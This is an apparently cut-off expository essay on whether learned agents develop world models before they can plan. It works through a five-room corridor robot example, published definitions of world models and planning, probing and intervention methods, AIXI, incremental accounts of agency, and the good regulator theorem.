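# Can learned agents model their world before they can plan?

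## What do "world model" and "planning" mean, and what would it be for one to come first?

An agent is an animal, robot or computer program that observes its surroundings and acts on what it observes. Some agents only react to what is in front of them. Others carry information about how their surroundings behave, which researchers call a world model. Some of those also plan, which means they work out where different courses of action would lead and choose among them. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the human mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events, and artificial intelligence researchers adopted much the same idea.

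Engineers build world models and planning into some AI systems. In model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent is trained by reward, they give the agent a component that predicts the world, and often a search procedure that uses the predictions. A model-free agent has no built-in component of this kind, and training adjusts its network so that its actions earn more reward. The network may still learn to predict internally, but no one has chosen in advance what the predictions are for. They might serve planning from the start, or they might first serve some simpler use, with planning added later or never. Telling these cases apart requires definitions that keep prediction and planning separate, and the published definitions disagree about where each begins.

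### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot is in one of five rooms in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It can move left, move right or wait. A move succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays where it is. It also stays put if it waits or tries to move into an end wall.

These facts are the corridor's *dynamics*, meaning how the world changes from one moment to the next, given what the agent does. They are usually written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of the next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and the action $a$. The state here is the robot's room, so there are fifteen probability distributions, one for each pairing of the five rooms and three actions. The robot's *policy* is its rule for turning what it has observed, and its goal if it has one, into an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes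 this as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions so far and $g$ is the task. Every controller has a policy, however crude, and the four that follow differ in how they implement it.

The crudest way for the robot to choose a move is to look it up in a table that lists a move for each observation. The camera reads the room number painted on the wall, and the table gives the move: right in rooms 1 to 3, wait in room 4, and left in room 5. If training produced these entries, each one is a *heuristic*, a learned rule that links a type of situation to an action without comparing alternatives. When the lights are off, only the entry for "dark" applies, so the robot makes the same move in every room.

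A tracking controller copes with the dark. It keeps a *state estimate*, an internal record of how the world is now, including parts the agent cannot currently observe. Suppose the lights fail while the robot is in room 3, and it moves right twice. After one move it is in room 3 with probability 0.2 and in room 4 with probability 0.8. The second move splits each of those cases again:

- room 3: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
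- room 4: (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.32
- room 5: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

Engineers call this the prediction step of a Bayesian filter. Zhu gives the general form with an integral, but for five rooms a sum will do. If $b(s)$ is the probability that the robot was in room $s$ before the move, the probability that it is in room $s'$ afterwards is

$$b'(s') = \sum_{s} b(s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The tracker then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities with any new observation. Suppose the robot has a bumper that always touches the end wall in room 5, and the bumper touches nothing. The probability of room 5 falls to zero, and the remaining 0.04 and 0.32 rescale to about 0.11 and 0.89. The tracker can now look up the most probable room in the old table, in place of the camera reading. If the robot only travels right in the dark, the tracker needs five of the fifteen distributions, and it applies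 them only to moves the robot has already made.

A third controller works with the lights on and takes its moves from the painted-number table. After choosing each move, it predicts the next room and compares the prediction with the room it reaches. One miss is weak evidence of a fault, since a fifth of all moves fail anyway. Three misses in a row happen by chance with probability 0.008, so at the third the robot stops and signals a jammed wheel. The controller makes predictions but doesn't use them to choose its moves. Five distributions are enough here too, one for the action the table prescribes in each room.

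The last controller simulates. Suppose the task is to stand in room 4 after exactly two actions, starting from room 3 in the dark. The controller compares the nine possible sequences. Right-right ends in room 4 with probability 0.32 and right-left with probability 0.16, while right-wait and wait-right each do so with probability 0.8, so the robot picks one of those two. This is *planning*, which means choosing an action by forming possible courses of action, predicting their consequences and comparing them against a goal. If the target changes to room 2, the controller can use the same fifteen distributions to find the new answer, whereas the table would need rewriting.

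The tracker and the monitor each have a *partial world model*, which covers only some states, some variables or a short stretch of time. (A state estimate with no dynamics would also count.) Neither of them plans. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, give a standard list of agent types, from table-driven agents through reflex agents and agents with memory to agents with goals. In this list, only agents with goals take future events into account. The monitor is about as simple as a predicting machine can be, but it isn't on the list.

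### What counts as a world model

The most carefully stated of the permissive definitions comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They deliberately leave the effects of actions for later work and ask only what it takes for a network to represent the current state of the world. Write the world as $W$ and the process that turns it into input data as $\alpha$. Cut the network at some middle layer, so that $f_1$ computes the internal activity from the input and $f_2$ computes the output from the activity. The activity contains a world model $M$ if there is a simple function $g$ such that

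$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha,$$

where $\varphi_1$ is a simple description of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. In words: one can look at the room and mark the position on the plan, or let the network look at the room and read the position off its activity, and the two routes have to agree. "Simple" often means linear. Without that restriction $g$ could do all the work by itself and the definition would be empty. Nor does flawless output suffice. A program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to call that a model of the game.

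They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A model is "learned" only if no equally simple function computes it from the input, and "emergent" only if no equally simple function computes it from the output. The corridor shows how easily the condition on inputs can fail. Suppose the network's input in the dark is the full list of moves. Away from the end walls, the robot's expected room is its starting room plus 0.8 for each move right and minus 0.8 for each move left, which gives 4.6 in the sum above. This is a linear function of the input, so recovering the expected room from the network's activity doesn't show that the network had to learn anything. The test can detect a learned model only near the end walls, where this sum no longer holds.

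Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model more strictly, as an approximation $\hat{P}$ of the transition function whose error stays within some bound $\epsilon$. They explicitly distinguish this from work that uses the term for representations of the state alone. A network that records only where the robot is can have a world model under Li and colleagues' definition, but not under this one. Even the tracker doesn't have one under this stricter definition, because it covers only the rightward moves.

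Recent surveys mostly define "world model" in terms of dynamics. *World Models* (2026) defines it as a learned representation of environment dynamics. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) centers its definition on state transitions, but notes that computer-vision researchers often apply the term to video generators, which they may judge by how the frames look. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) divides a world model into observation, state and dynamics. Zhu's definition is broader and includes a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics.

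Much of this disagreement is about terminology. We can reserve "world model" for internal information from which the dynamics can be predicted, and treat a state estimate as one part of it, without giving up anything either side cares about. The distinction matters when someone cites a map from a network's activity to the current position of a board game as evidence that the network can predict, because such a map only identifies the current position and doesn't forecast later ones.

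### What counts as planning

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest criteria for planning. Its definition had to apply to an agent with no built-in world model, in this case one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The paper defines a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. How the agent makes its predictions does not matter. By these criteria, the corridor monitor does not plan, because it never forms a sequence of actions. Neither does a robot that simulates routes and ranks them correctly but then moves by its table regardless, because its plans do not guide its actions.

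Bush and colleagues consider only planning at the moment of decision. They exclude "background planning", in which an agent uses a world model during training to improve its policy. In the corridor example, this would be a robot that runs simulations overnight, stores the best moves in a table and only looks them up during the day. The robot does not plan during the day, although it used planning to make the table. This makes it harder to reconstruct the order of events from a finished system, because a policy can remain in use after the planning that produced it has stopped.

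Researchers who study language models use "planning" differently. These models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the researchers ask whether a model selects a later word in advance. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, count a model as planning only if it has an internal feature that encodes a future token, and if suppressing that feature early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the future token from the text. If the feature takes effect only just before the word appears, they call it improvisation. By this standard Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, improvised when it answered a line of verse ending in "grab it" with a line ending in "habit". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, similarly require a representation that causes both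 the later word and the context that allows the word to fit. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, the largest whose internal features they studied, features for "accountant" lead the network to print "an" rather than "a".

Neither test shows whether the model compared alternatives. A corridor robot whose stored flag for "room 5" makes it always move right would essentially pass both, even though it doesn't simulate or rank any options. Planners commit to a destination in this way, but so does a table with one column per destination. Evidence of this kind from language models therefore only partly bears on planning in Bush and colleagues' sense.

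### Three senses of "before"

The definition of planning partly answers the question. If planning includes predicting consequences, an agent cannot plan without some predictive information, so planning cannot come first. Planning could still arise together with the world model or after it, and "before" can describe a gap between them in at least three ways.

The weakest claim is that a world model can exist without planning. The tracker and the monitor show this for hand-designed controllers. Showing it for learned systems requires a trained network that predicts but does not search.

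A stronger claim is that the model appears before the planning within one training run or one evolutionary lineage. A finished network can't show this by itself, so for machines the evidence has to come from checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at successive moments in its training. The weaker claim can be true when this one is false. For example, a network might acquire prediction and search at the same checkpoint, even though the prediction would survive if one removed the search.

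World modeling might also come before planning in order of size, with smaller systems having a world model and only larger ones using it to plan. Hanna and Ameisen found something like this pattern in Qwen-3 models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. These models could work out how many dogs remained in a simple subtraction problem, but failed to choose the matching verb and produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog". However, knowing an answer is less than having a model of dynamics, and the 14-billion-parameter model did not grow out of the smaller ones, so ranking models by size does not show the order in which a single model acquires these abilities. The boundary between sizes is also not sharp. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters already had some of the relevant features, and when Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the activity of those features by five, the models did much better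 on the sentences that needed "an".

A failure to find planning in a small model is even harder to interpret. Earlier work had reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, picks its rhyme before it writes the line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for the same mechanism in much smaller open models and found that the line break before the new line, where the plan should be, had no effect on the rhyme across 8,640 composed lines. The paper lists three possible explanations: the models are too small, the method cannot detect their plans, or they choose the rhyme only when they reach it.

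### Three grades of evidence

Whichever sense is meant, researchers need a way to find out what a network contains. The most common tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that they train to read a given piece of information from the network's internal activity. To test the corridor tracker, they would record its activity and the robot's true room over many runs, fit a linear classifier to predict the room from the activity, and check it on new runs. A good score might only mean that the probe had learned to compute the answer itself, so Bush and colleagues compared their probes with ones given only the raw observation.

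Even with that control, a probe shows only that the information is present. Li and colleagues point out that one part of a network's activity could contain a perfect world model while only the other part feeds the output. In a simpler example from Hanna and Ameisen, a model always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read its future tokens because they are highly predictable, but the model doesn't need to plan any of them.

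*Causal intervention* tests whether a network uses the information it encodes, by changing its internal activity and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Li and colleagues recount a classic example, a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews and had a single neuron that tracked the writer's sentiment. Fixing the neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made the text positive. In the corridor, one would overwrite the tracker's "room 4" with "room 2" and check whether the robot moves right instead of waiting.

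The tracker would pass this test even though it does not plan. To show that an agent plans, an experimenter has to intervene on something that looks like a plan and also show that the agent had evaluated it. Interventions can also break the network, and Nainani and colleagues label cases where the altered model produces nonsense "can't say". More fundamentally, Richens and colleagues argue that the method risks circularity, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly when someone alters its internal state comes close to assuming that it already has a causal world model. This worry is weaker when the experiment could have counted against the hypothesis, as it would have if the robot had ignored the overwritten room.

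The remaining grade is information that one can recover from behaviour alone, without looking inside the network. Richens and colleagues prove that this is possible, within an error bound, for agents competent enough at goals with several sub-goals. The intuition is that an agent's choices between goals depend on how likely each one is to succeed, so one can work out the probabilities from enough choices. The painted-number table prescribes the same moves whether the wheels slip one time in five or two in five, so one can't recover the slip probability from its moves.

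Behavioural recovery works on systems whose internals are secret, and it ties the model to what the agent can do. It shows that the policy encodes the dynamics but, as Richens and colleagues say explicitly, not that the agent uses them to plan. They also concede that the method can underestimate what an agent has learned, for instance when planning errors spoil its performance. The corridor monitor is a worse case for the method, because it makes exactly the same moves as the bare table until a wheel jams or the robot has a run of bad luck. Until then, an outside observer would have no sign that it predicts anything.

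## How could an agent be built up in small steps, and how does that differ from starting with an ideal one?

An engineer can give the corridor robot a table, a tracker or a planner regardless of whether any of these could have developed from another. Training and evolution, by contrast, change an existing system a little at a time and mostly keep the changes that help, so a part that is useless until three other parts are in place is unlikely to survive. Some theories of agency start from an *idealised agent*, which chooses the best action given its beliefs and goal, and leave open how such an agent could come to exist. An *incremental account* explains agency as a series of small changes, each of which must be useful when it appears.

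### Starting from the ideal

The best-known ideal agent comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 considered a person choosing among acts whose outcomes depend on the unknown state of the world. Savage asked that the person's preferences be consistent in certain ways. For example, a preference between two acts should not depend on states in which both have the same outcome. If the preferences meet all the conditions, there are probabilities $P(s)$ and utilities $u$ such that the person always prefers the act with the highest expected utility,

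$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(a(s)),$$

where $a(s)$ is the outcome of act $a$ in state $s$. The theorem concerns choices only. The person need not store the probabilities or work out the sum, and a table that happened to prescribe the same acts would satisfy the conditions equally well.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines an ideal agent for a world it does not know in advance. The agent, called AIXI, acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again, for some large number of cycles. Write $V^{pq}$ for the total reward that a policy $p$ collects in an environment $q$. If the agent knew the probability $\mu(q)$ of each environment, its best policy would be the one that maximises the sum of $\mu(q)V^{pq}$ over all of them. AIXI lacks this knowledge, so Hutter replaces $\mu$ with a universal distribution $\xi$, adapted from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction:

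$$p^{*} = \arg\max_p \sum_q \xi(q)\, V^{pq}.$$

The distribution covers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to shorter programs. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so a program starts with about a thousandth of the weight of one that is ten bits shorter.

AIXI is meant to define perfect performance rather than to be built. Hutter assumes unlimited computing power, and even then no program can calculate AIXI's choices exactly. A cut-down version does better than any other agent with computing time $t$ and program length $l$, but its own computing time is of the order $t \cdot 2^l$, which is about $10^{30}$ times $t$ for programs of only 100 bits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes one workable approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, which combines a learned predictor with a randomised tree search.

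AIXI's formula separates prediction from choice. Removing the maximisation leaves Solomonoff's predictor, which forecasts observations but never picks an action, so a world model without planning makes sense even in the idealised approach. However, the approach gives no order of development. If anything, planning comes first in AIXI, because its search is complete in the first cycle, when its beliefs are still spread over every computable world, and experience improves only the beliefs. The lack of an order follows from the method. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, derive the theory from demands on an agent's external behaviour, such as rationality and consistency over time. A half-built agent fails those demands, and the theory doesn't describe it any further.

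### Parts that must be useful early

Thane Ruthenis, who works on agent foundations (roughly, the theory of what agents are), thinks that starting from the finished ideal is backwards. In three posts from 2022, Ruthenis argues that evolution and stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks through many small adjustments, are both incremental, and that agency is too complex for either to produce all at once. Ruthenis concludes that one should ask what each building block of agency was good for before the others existed. The posts contain arguments but no experiments, so their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

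Building an agent in small steps does not guarantee that its world model comes before planning. For example, a corridor robot that compares just two moves, using a rough guess about where each leads, would already plan a little, and training could improve the guesses and the comparison together. To conclude that the model comes first, Ruthenis needs the further claim that a model is useful before the agent compares any options.

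### When stored responses run out

In *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*, Ruthenis begins with an agent that has only a store of situations and good responses to them. A response is good if it leaves the agent able to obtain most of the value still available. The main assumption is that the more alike two states of the world are, the more likely a good action in one is to be good in the other. The simplest agent therefore finds the stored observation closest to the present one and copies the response. A better agent blends the responses from several near matches, and an even better one also keeps adding its successes to the store after training ends. All three agents can compare situations by their surface appearance.

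But memory, training time and data are limited. Ruthenis generously supposes that the agent uses its space as well as possible, storing cases that differ from each other as much as they can. Let $r$ be the distance over which a stored response still tends to work, and $\bar d$ the average distance from a random state of the world to the nearest stored case. Roughly, when $\bar d > r$, copying and blending fail as a rule. (Ruthenis also derives longer formulas for quantities like these, but calls them unwieldy.)

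At this point, Ruthenis proposes, the agent's processing splits into two functions. One takes in the store and the recent observations, and returns a probability distribution over the present state of the world. The other turns likely states into actions. There is now a *selection pressure* towards accurate modelling, meaning that training or evolution favours systems that model the world accurately over systems that don't.

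In the terms used for the corridor, the coverage argument establishes a state estimate but not dynamics. Some state estimates rely on dynamics, as the tracker's did in the dark, but the argument doesn't require this.

Ruthenis also stops short of concluding that the agent plans. The definition of a good action refers to a search through possible futures, but Ruthenis is "hesitant" to infer that the function that picks actions also contains a search, because it might get from state to action more as a calculator does.

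This caution is right, and it exposes a gap earlier in the argument. If an agent's stored cases are all too far from its present state, it can't use them even when it knows that state exactly. In a longer corridor, with rooms numbered 100 to 600 and a charger in every room whose number ends in 0, five stored responses are not enough. A robot that knows for certain it is in room 312 still has no move to copy. It needs a small rule: wait if the last digit is 0, go left if it is 1 to 5, and go right otherwise. This rule is a calculator in Ruthenis's sense. It doesn't forecast or compare anything, but the robot needs it to make any use of the state estimate.

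A state estimate does help immediately when states that call for different actions look the same. This was true of the original corridor in the dark, where the tracker could use the old table unchanged. So hidden information is a better starting point for the incremental account than sparse coverage.

The assumption about similar states also needs more work. Ruthenis admits not knowing which measure of distance would make it true. Physical distance fails because a universe with its far-off galaxies reshuffled differs enormously from ours, yet a newly created AI should act almost the same way in both. It would have to act very differently if aliens had built it on a planet otherwise similar to ours. Even in the corridor, the neighbouring rooms 3, 4 and 5 call for three different moves.

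### Short rules and long tables

The number of stored responses an agent needs grows quickly with the number of features it must respond to. In an invented example (not one of Ruthenis's), twenty pumps stand in a ring, each either working or jammed, and a mechanic can repair one pump an hour. The pumps have $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of states, and a full table of responses needs an entry for each.

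Suppose that a pump's chance of working in the next hour depends only on whether it and its two neighbours are working now. The rule for one pump covers three features and needs $2^3 = 8$ entries, so the rules for the whole ring of twenty need 20 × 8 = 160. One more line, stating that a repaired pump works, covers the mechanic's repairs. With forty pumps, the rules need 320 entries, while the table needs about 1.1 trillion.

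The model saves memory only because of the way the pumps interact. If any pattern could lead to any other with its own probability, a table of the dynamics would need an entry for every pair of patterns, or $2^{40}$ in all. That is about a million times as many as the table of responses needs, so an agent short of memory would do better to memorise its responses. A shortage of memory therefore favours a model of the dynamics only where the world has structure that keeps the model small.

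The 160 entries give probabilities, such as the chance that pump 7 jams when pump 8 is jammed, but they don't specify which of the two to repair first. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, use a nearly identical example, in which an administrator looks after a ring of computers whose failures spread to their neighbours. They note that finding the best actions exactly can remain intractable even when the rules are compact, because the usual methods work with a value for every state. Their algorithms approximate those values, and they report results on problems with more than $10^{40}$ states.

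Comparing a model with the million-entry table is unfair, however. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that although a policy nominally needs an entry for every state, a decision tree can often express it far more briefly. The one-line rule "Repair the first jammed pump clockwise from the gate" covers all 1,048,576 combinations. It may not be a good policy, but to show that limited memory favours a model, one would have to show that no policy this short is good enough.

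Given a standard assumption in the theory of computation, some worlds have short rules but no policy of reasonable size that comes even roughly close to the best possible reward. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, by Allender, Arora and colleagues, proves this by building worlds from a game. In the game, the agent plays a prover with unlimited computing power, who tries to convince a weak verifier who asks random questions. The verifier is an ordinary program, and each bit of its next configuration depends on only a few bits of the present one, so the rules of the world are short. If a compact policy played well in all these worlds, the prover would not need unlimited power, which would contradict widely held beliefs about which problems are hard.

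*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) gives an easier example. An agent receives a logical formula. It can give up at once for a reward of 0.5, or it can set the variables one by one and earn 1 if the formula comes out true and nothing otherwise. These rules are easy to write down, but to make the right first move the agent must know whether any setting makes the formula true, which is an NP-complete problem. Feng and Zhong also construct worlds where the rules and the best policy are both simple, so the best policy isn't always more complex than the rules. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) claims that simple rules commonly go with a much more complex value function, which gives the reward an agent can expect from each state onwards. But an agent can act well without that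 function, so the claim has less bearing on whether acting is harder than predicting.

These results support the idea of a halfway stage, since they show that knowing how a world works can be far easier than knowing what to do in it. They are less encouraging about the next step, planning. A policy of reasonable size could include a fast planning procedure, so Allender and colleagues' theorem rules out such a procedure too. In their worlds, even a perfect model would not let an agent plan well in a reasonable time.

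### When the reward is far away

Ruthenis finds a different source of pressure in *Convergence Towards World-Models*. The environment is a network of variables, and each variable's next value depends on the current values of certain others, called its parents. The agent observes some variables and sets some, and its reward depends on variables that may be several links away.

Suppose the reward depends on keeping one variable at a target value. If the agent sets that variable directly, it has nothing to work out. If the variable is one link away, the action takes effect a step later and the variable's other parents also affect it, so the right action depends on their values too. If there is another variable in between, the effect takes two steps. The agent then has to allow for the intermediate variable's other parents now and the target's other parents one step later, which depend on their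 own parents now. Ruthenis calls this widening set of variables a "causality cone".

In the ring of pumps, a pump's state one hour from now depends on three pumps, its state two hours from now on five, and its state $k$ hours from now on $2k+1$. By ten hours, it depends on the whole ring. If each variable had three parents and no two variables shared any, the number would grow as 3, 9, 27. Ruthenis notes that this growth is not inevitable, because influences can cancel out and a summary of many variables may be enough.

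An agent that starts with no knowledge of its world can only link what it observes to what it does. In Ruthenis's account, the agent's world model then grows one link at a time, so that its heuristics can refer to the hidden causes of what it observes, and then to the causes of those. The model and the heuristics grow together, with each extension of the model allowing heuristics that deal with more distant rewards.

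Unlike the coverage argument, this one includes dynamics. The agent can compute the next state from the network's structure, an estimate of the present state and an intended action. It can do this for only part of its model, because predicting a variable requires the values of its parents, and some parents are missing at the model's edge. Its predictions therefore lose a layer with each step into the future. A model that reaches five links out can forecast four links out for the next step and three for the step after. This is a partial world model, and here there is a reason for it to be both narrow and short-sighted.

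Ruthenis is less convincing on how the growth begins. Any learner has to work out which actions earned the reward, a problem called credit assignment. Ruthenis argues that any solution to it conveys information about the structure of the environment, so even blind guessing at heuristics builds up an implicit world model. This stretches the term "world model" too far. The corridor robot's painted-number table could come from this kind of learning, yet no one could recover the dynamics from it.

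The conclusion is also stronger than the argument supports. According to Ruthenis, a system doesn't know which features of the world determine its reward, so it will tend to learn as many of them as possible. (The older good regulator theorem is a similar attempt to infer a model from successful control.) But the coverage argument relied on limited memory, and the same limit applies here. An agent that uses memory for variables unrelated to its reward has less left for the ones that matter, and training by reward alone doesn't reinforce the extra knowledge. The causal-distance argument supports only a pressure to model the variables between the agent's actions and its reward, plus whatever interferes with them.

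Ruthenis uses "heuristic" more broadly than usual, for any rule that checks part of the agent's world model and responds. The response may be fixed, or it may come from a lookup table, a calculation on the model, or planning, which is a search for actions that would bring about a particular result. Such a search might cover only one subject. A chess player, for example, could plan moves while handling the rest of life by habit. If so, there may be no single moment when an agent moves from modelling to planning, because each region of its model could make the change separately or not at all.

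### An objective before a model

*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* contains the fullest account of the three, about a network learning to play platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through a series of levels. Ruthenis labels the post highly speculative and expects its details to be wrong, but the order of events it proposes is still worth following. One reader commented that the post needed a concrete example followed through every step, perhaps an AI learning to play Minecraft.

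The network starts with heuristics, such as jumping when a projectile approaches. Suppose the height of the character's jump then varies between levels. The network learns to test the jump at the start of each level and adjust its timing. This is still easy because height is a single number and one formula works for every value.

Combinations of rules are harder. In some levels the jump button also fires a shot, and there may be vases to protect, enemies to kill and spikes on the ceiling. With twenty rules that can each be on or off, there would again be over a million kinds of level, too many for the network to store an adjustment for each. It therefore has to find its adjustments by trial and error during the level, still without planning. Ruthenis argues that trial and error requires a standard of success, so the network comes to contain an objective, or at least something that correlated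 with success in training.

Experiments can be costly, because a stray shot may break a vase. The network would do better to practise in imagination, and for this it needs a model of how shots, vases and spikes behave in such games. The model can be generic, with no record of the level the character is in now. Only as levels become more varied does the network start modelling its actual surroundings, and it can then try out sequences of actions in the model and carry out the most promising one. (Ruthenis expects planning to take over the network from there.)

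In this sequence the objective comes before the world model, which fits poorly with a simple story in which a system first learns how the world works and only later acquires something to aim at. The two posts also differ on which part of a world model comes first. In the coverage argument, the agent estimates the present state and may have no model of dynamics, whereas the game-playing network has a model of general dynamics before it has any model of the present situation.

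Practising in an imagined level to improve one's habits is background planning, which Bush and colleagues excluded from their definition of planning. On their definition, the network has a world model before it plans. If background planning counted, the network's first use of the model would already be a form of planning, and there would be no gap between modelling and planning.

An agent may not always need an internal objective before it can learn by trial and error. If the game displays a score, the network can keep whatever raises it, so the standard of success can remain outside the network. In the post on coverage, Ruthenis also describes a way of learning on the job without evaluating anything. The system treats its own past actions as good ones, as the language model GPT-3 seemed to do with its own output. This is a poor method for protecting vases, but it doesn't require an internal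 objective.

### Planning learned from others, or supplied by them

All three posts assume that a system's planning grows out of its own heuristics and its own model. More radically, people may mostly learn long-range planning from each other, as a collection of separate habits rather than one general procedure. Someone who starts paying into a pension at twenty-five has probably not simulated their old age under several policies. Their employer enrolled them, or their parents told them to. Direct feedback could hardly have taught them, because it arrives forty years too late. Habits that worked out well for earlier generations spread by imitation, so behaviour can look far-sighted even when nobody involved has looked very far ahead.

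On this view, an agent can plan before it has a large world model. A simple model like "pay in now, have money later" is enough to plan with, and a person can learn it from others in an afternoon. Language models could learn to plan in a similar way, by imitating text in which people set out options and choose between them. They would then learn about the world and about planning at the same time, from the same text.

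The evidence for this social account is introspection and everyday observation, which is about as weak as the evidence for Ruthenis's platform-game story. The account fits pensions better than it fits a driver who finds a way round a closed road, although it allows that people have general skills for dealing with their immediate surroundings. Imitation also explains only where a procedure came from. If a language model has learned from human examples to list three options, predict the result of each and act on the best, it still plans by Bush and colleagues' criteria. So the social account is a serious alternative explanation of how planning arises, but it gives much less reason to doubt that planning exists.

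The parts of an agent may also never have to come together in one system. Agency can be roughly divided into having goals, understanding the situation, planning and being able to act, and different systems can supply each part. A satellite navigation system has a map and a search procedure, while the driver chooses the destination and steers. MC-AIXI-CTW is also divided, since its designers attached the tree search to the predictor. In the later *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis aims to produce standalone world models, which only makes sense if a world model can exist without the rest of the agent.

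When engineers add a planner to a world model, they decide the order of development, so no selection pressure is needed to explain it. Such systems don't show what happens when training has to produce everything. In a trained network, the model and the planner may be entangled, with no clear boundary between them. But systems with a separate model and planner are evidence against the idea that an agent needs its own objective before it can plan. A car's navigation system, for example, has no destination until the driver enters an address, and it can plan a route to whichever address that is.

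## Must an agent that reaches distant goals have learned a world model?

Ruthenis's arguments suggest that training will often favour agents with world models. A much stronger claim is that no agent can succeed without one, however the agent was produced. If that were true, one could infer from an agent's success alone that it has a world model. The claim usually rests on one of two theorems, published 55 years apart. The older theorem has a weaker proof, despite its better slogan.

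### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, which are devices or organisms that keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant, who has to allow for the bird's angle, the wind and the light. The system is in some state $S$, the regulator makes a response $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the entropy of $Z$ is as low as possible. (Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same.)

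The proof starts with a regulator that, in one state, sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes a response that leads to outcome 2. It could reduce the entropy by always choosing whichever outcome is already more common overall. So an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must all lead to the same outcome. Any randomness left in its responses doesn't affect the outcome, and removing it leaves a fixed function from states to responses, $R = h(S)$. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They concede that some optimal regulators are not models and describe those as unnecessarily complex, but their existence makes the "every" in the paper's title wrong even by the paper's own definition.

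The bigger problem is that the theorem's definition of a model is too broad. The painted-number table from the corridor qualifies because it assigns one move to each room, even though it contains nothing about where the moves lead. Richens and colleagues point out that $h$ could even be constant, with the same response in every state. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success. A robot that always moves left will almost certainly end up in room 1, so its outcome has low entropy even if its charger is in room 4. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) objects more generally that the theorem's definition covers systems that don't use a model.

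Wentworth (2021) also objects, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, that the proof assumes the regulator sees the state directly, so a regulator that merely copied the state to its output would count as modelling it. In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator receives some data, stores a summary in memory, and only then receives more data that determine which of many decision problems it faces.

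Suppose a robot hears sounds from which it can work out the probability $p$ that a door is open. It will earn 1 for getting through and lose $c$ for hitting a closed door, so it should try the door if $p > c/(1+c)$. If $c$ is always 1, the robot only has to remember whether $p$ is above one half. But suppose it learns $c$ only after the sounds have stopped, and $c$ could be any positive number. Then it can't treat $p = 0.6$ and $p = 0.9$ alike, because at $c = 4$ the threshold is 0.8. Any two values of $p$ have a possible threshold between them, so the robot has to remember $p$ itself, but it can forget everything else about the sounds.

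Wentworth proves a general version of this, in which the smallest summary that still allows optimal decisions is equivalent to the posterior (the probabilities of the possible states given the data). The result holds only if any two different posteriors call for different choices in at least one of the decision problems. The regulator here does contain a model. In the corridor, however, that model would be a state estimate, and it would include dynamics only if the unknown facts included something like the slip rate. The conditions are also strict, since a trained network may neither decide optimally nor use memory sparingly. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the original result in another direction, to regulators that see the system imperfectly and to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

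In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) drop the demand for simplicity. They prove that whenever an agent is a good regulator, meaning that it can keep itself and its environment within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment that change with its sensory input. But these beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, and they may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain how many simple artificial creatures perform tasks with no apparent model. For the same reason, the theorem can't help to distinguish agents that have learned to predict from agents that haven't.

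### A competent agent, defined by its goals

Richens and colleagues require much more of the agent, which lets them recover the actual dynamics. Their world has finitely many states, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent always sees the current state and follows a policy with no randomness. It must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out accidents it can't recover from.

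The agent receives a goal and has to act on it. A simple goal is to reach certain states, or to take certain actions there, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and alternatives can be joined with "or". *Goal depth*, written $n$, is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve to reach the goal, counted along the longest sequence if there are alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can either repair a broken machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The better option depends on how likely the repair is to fail.

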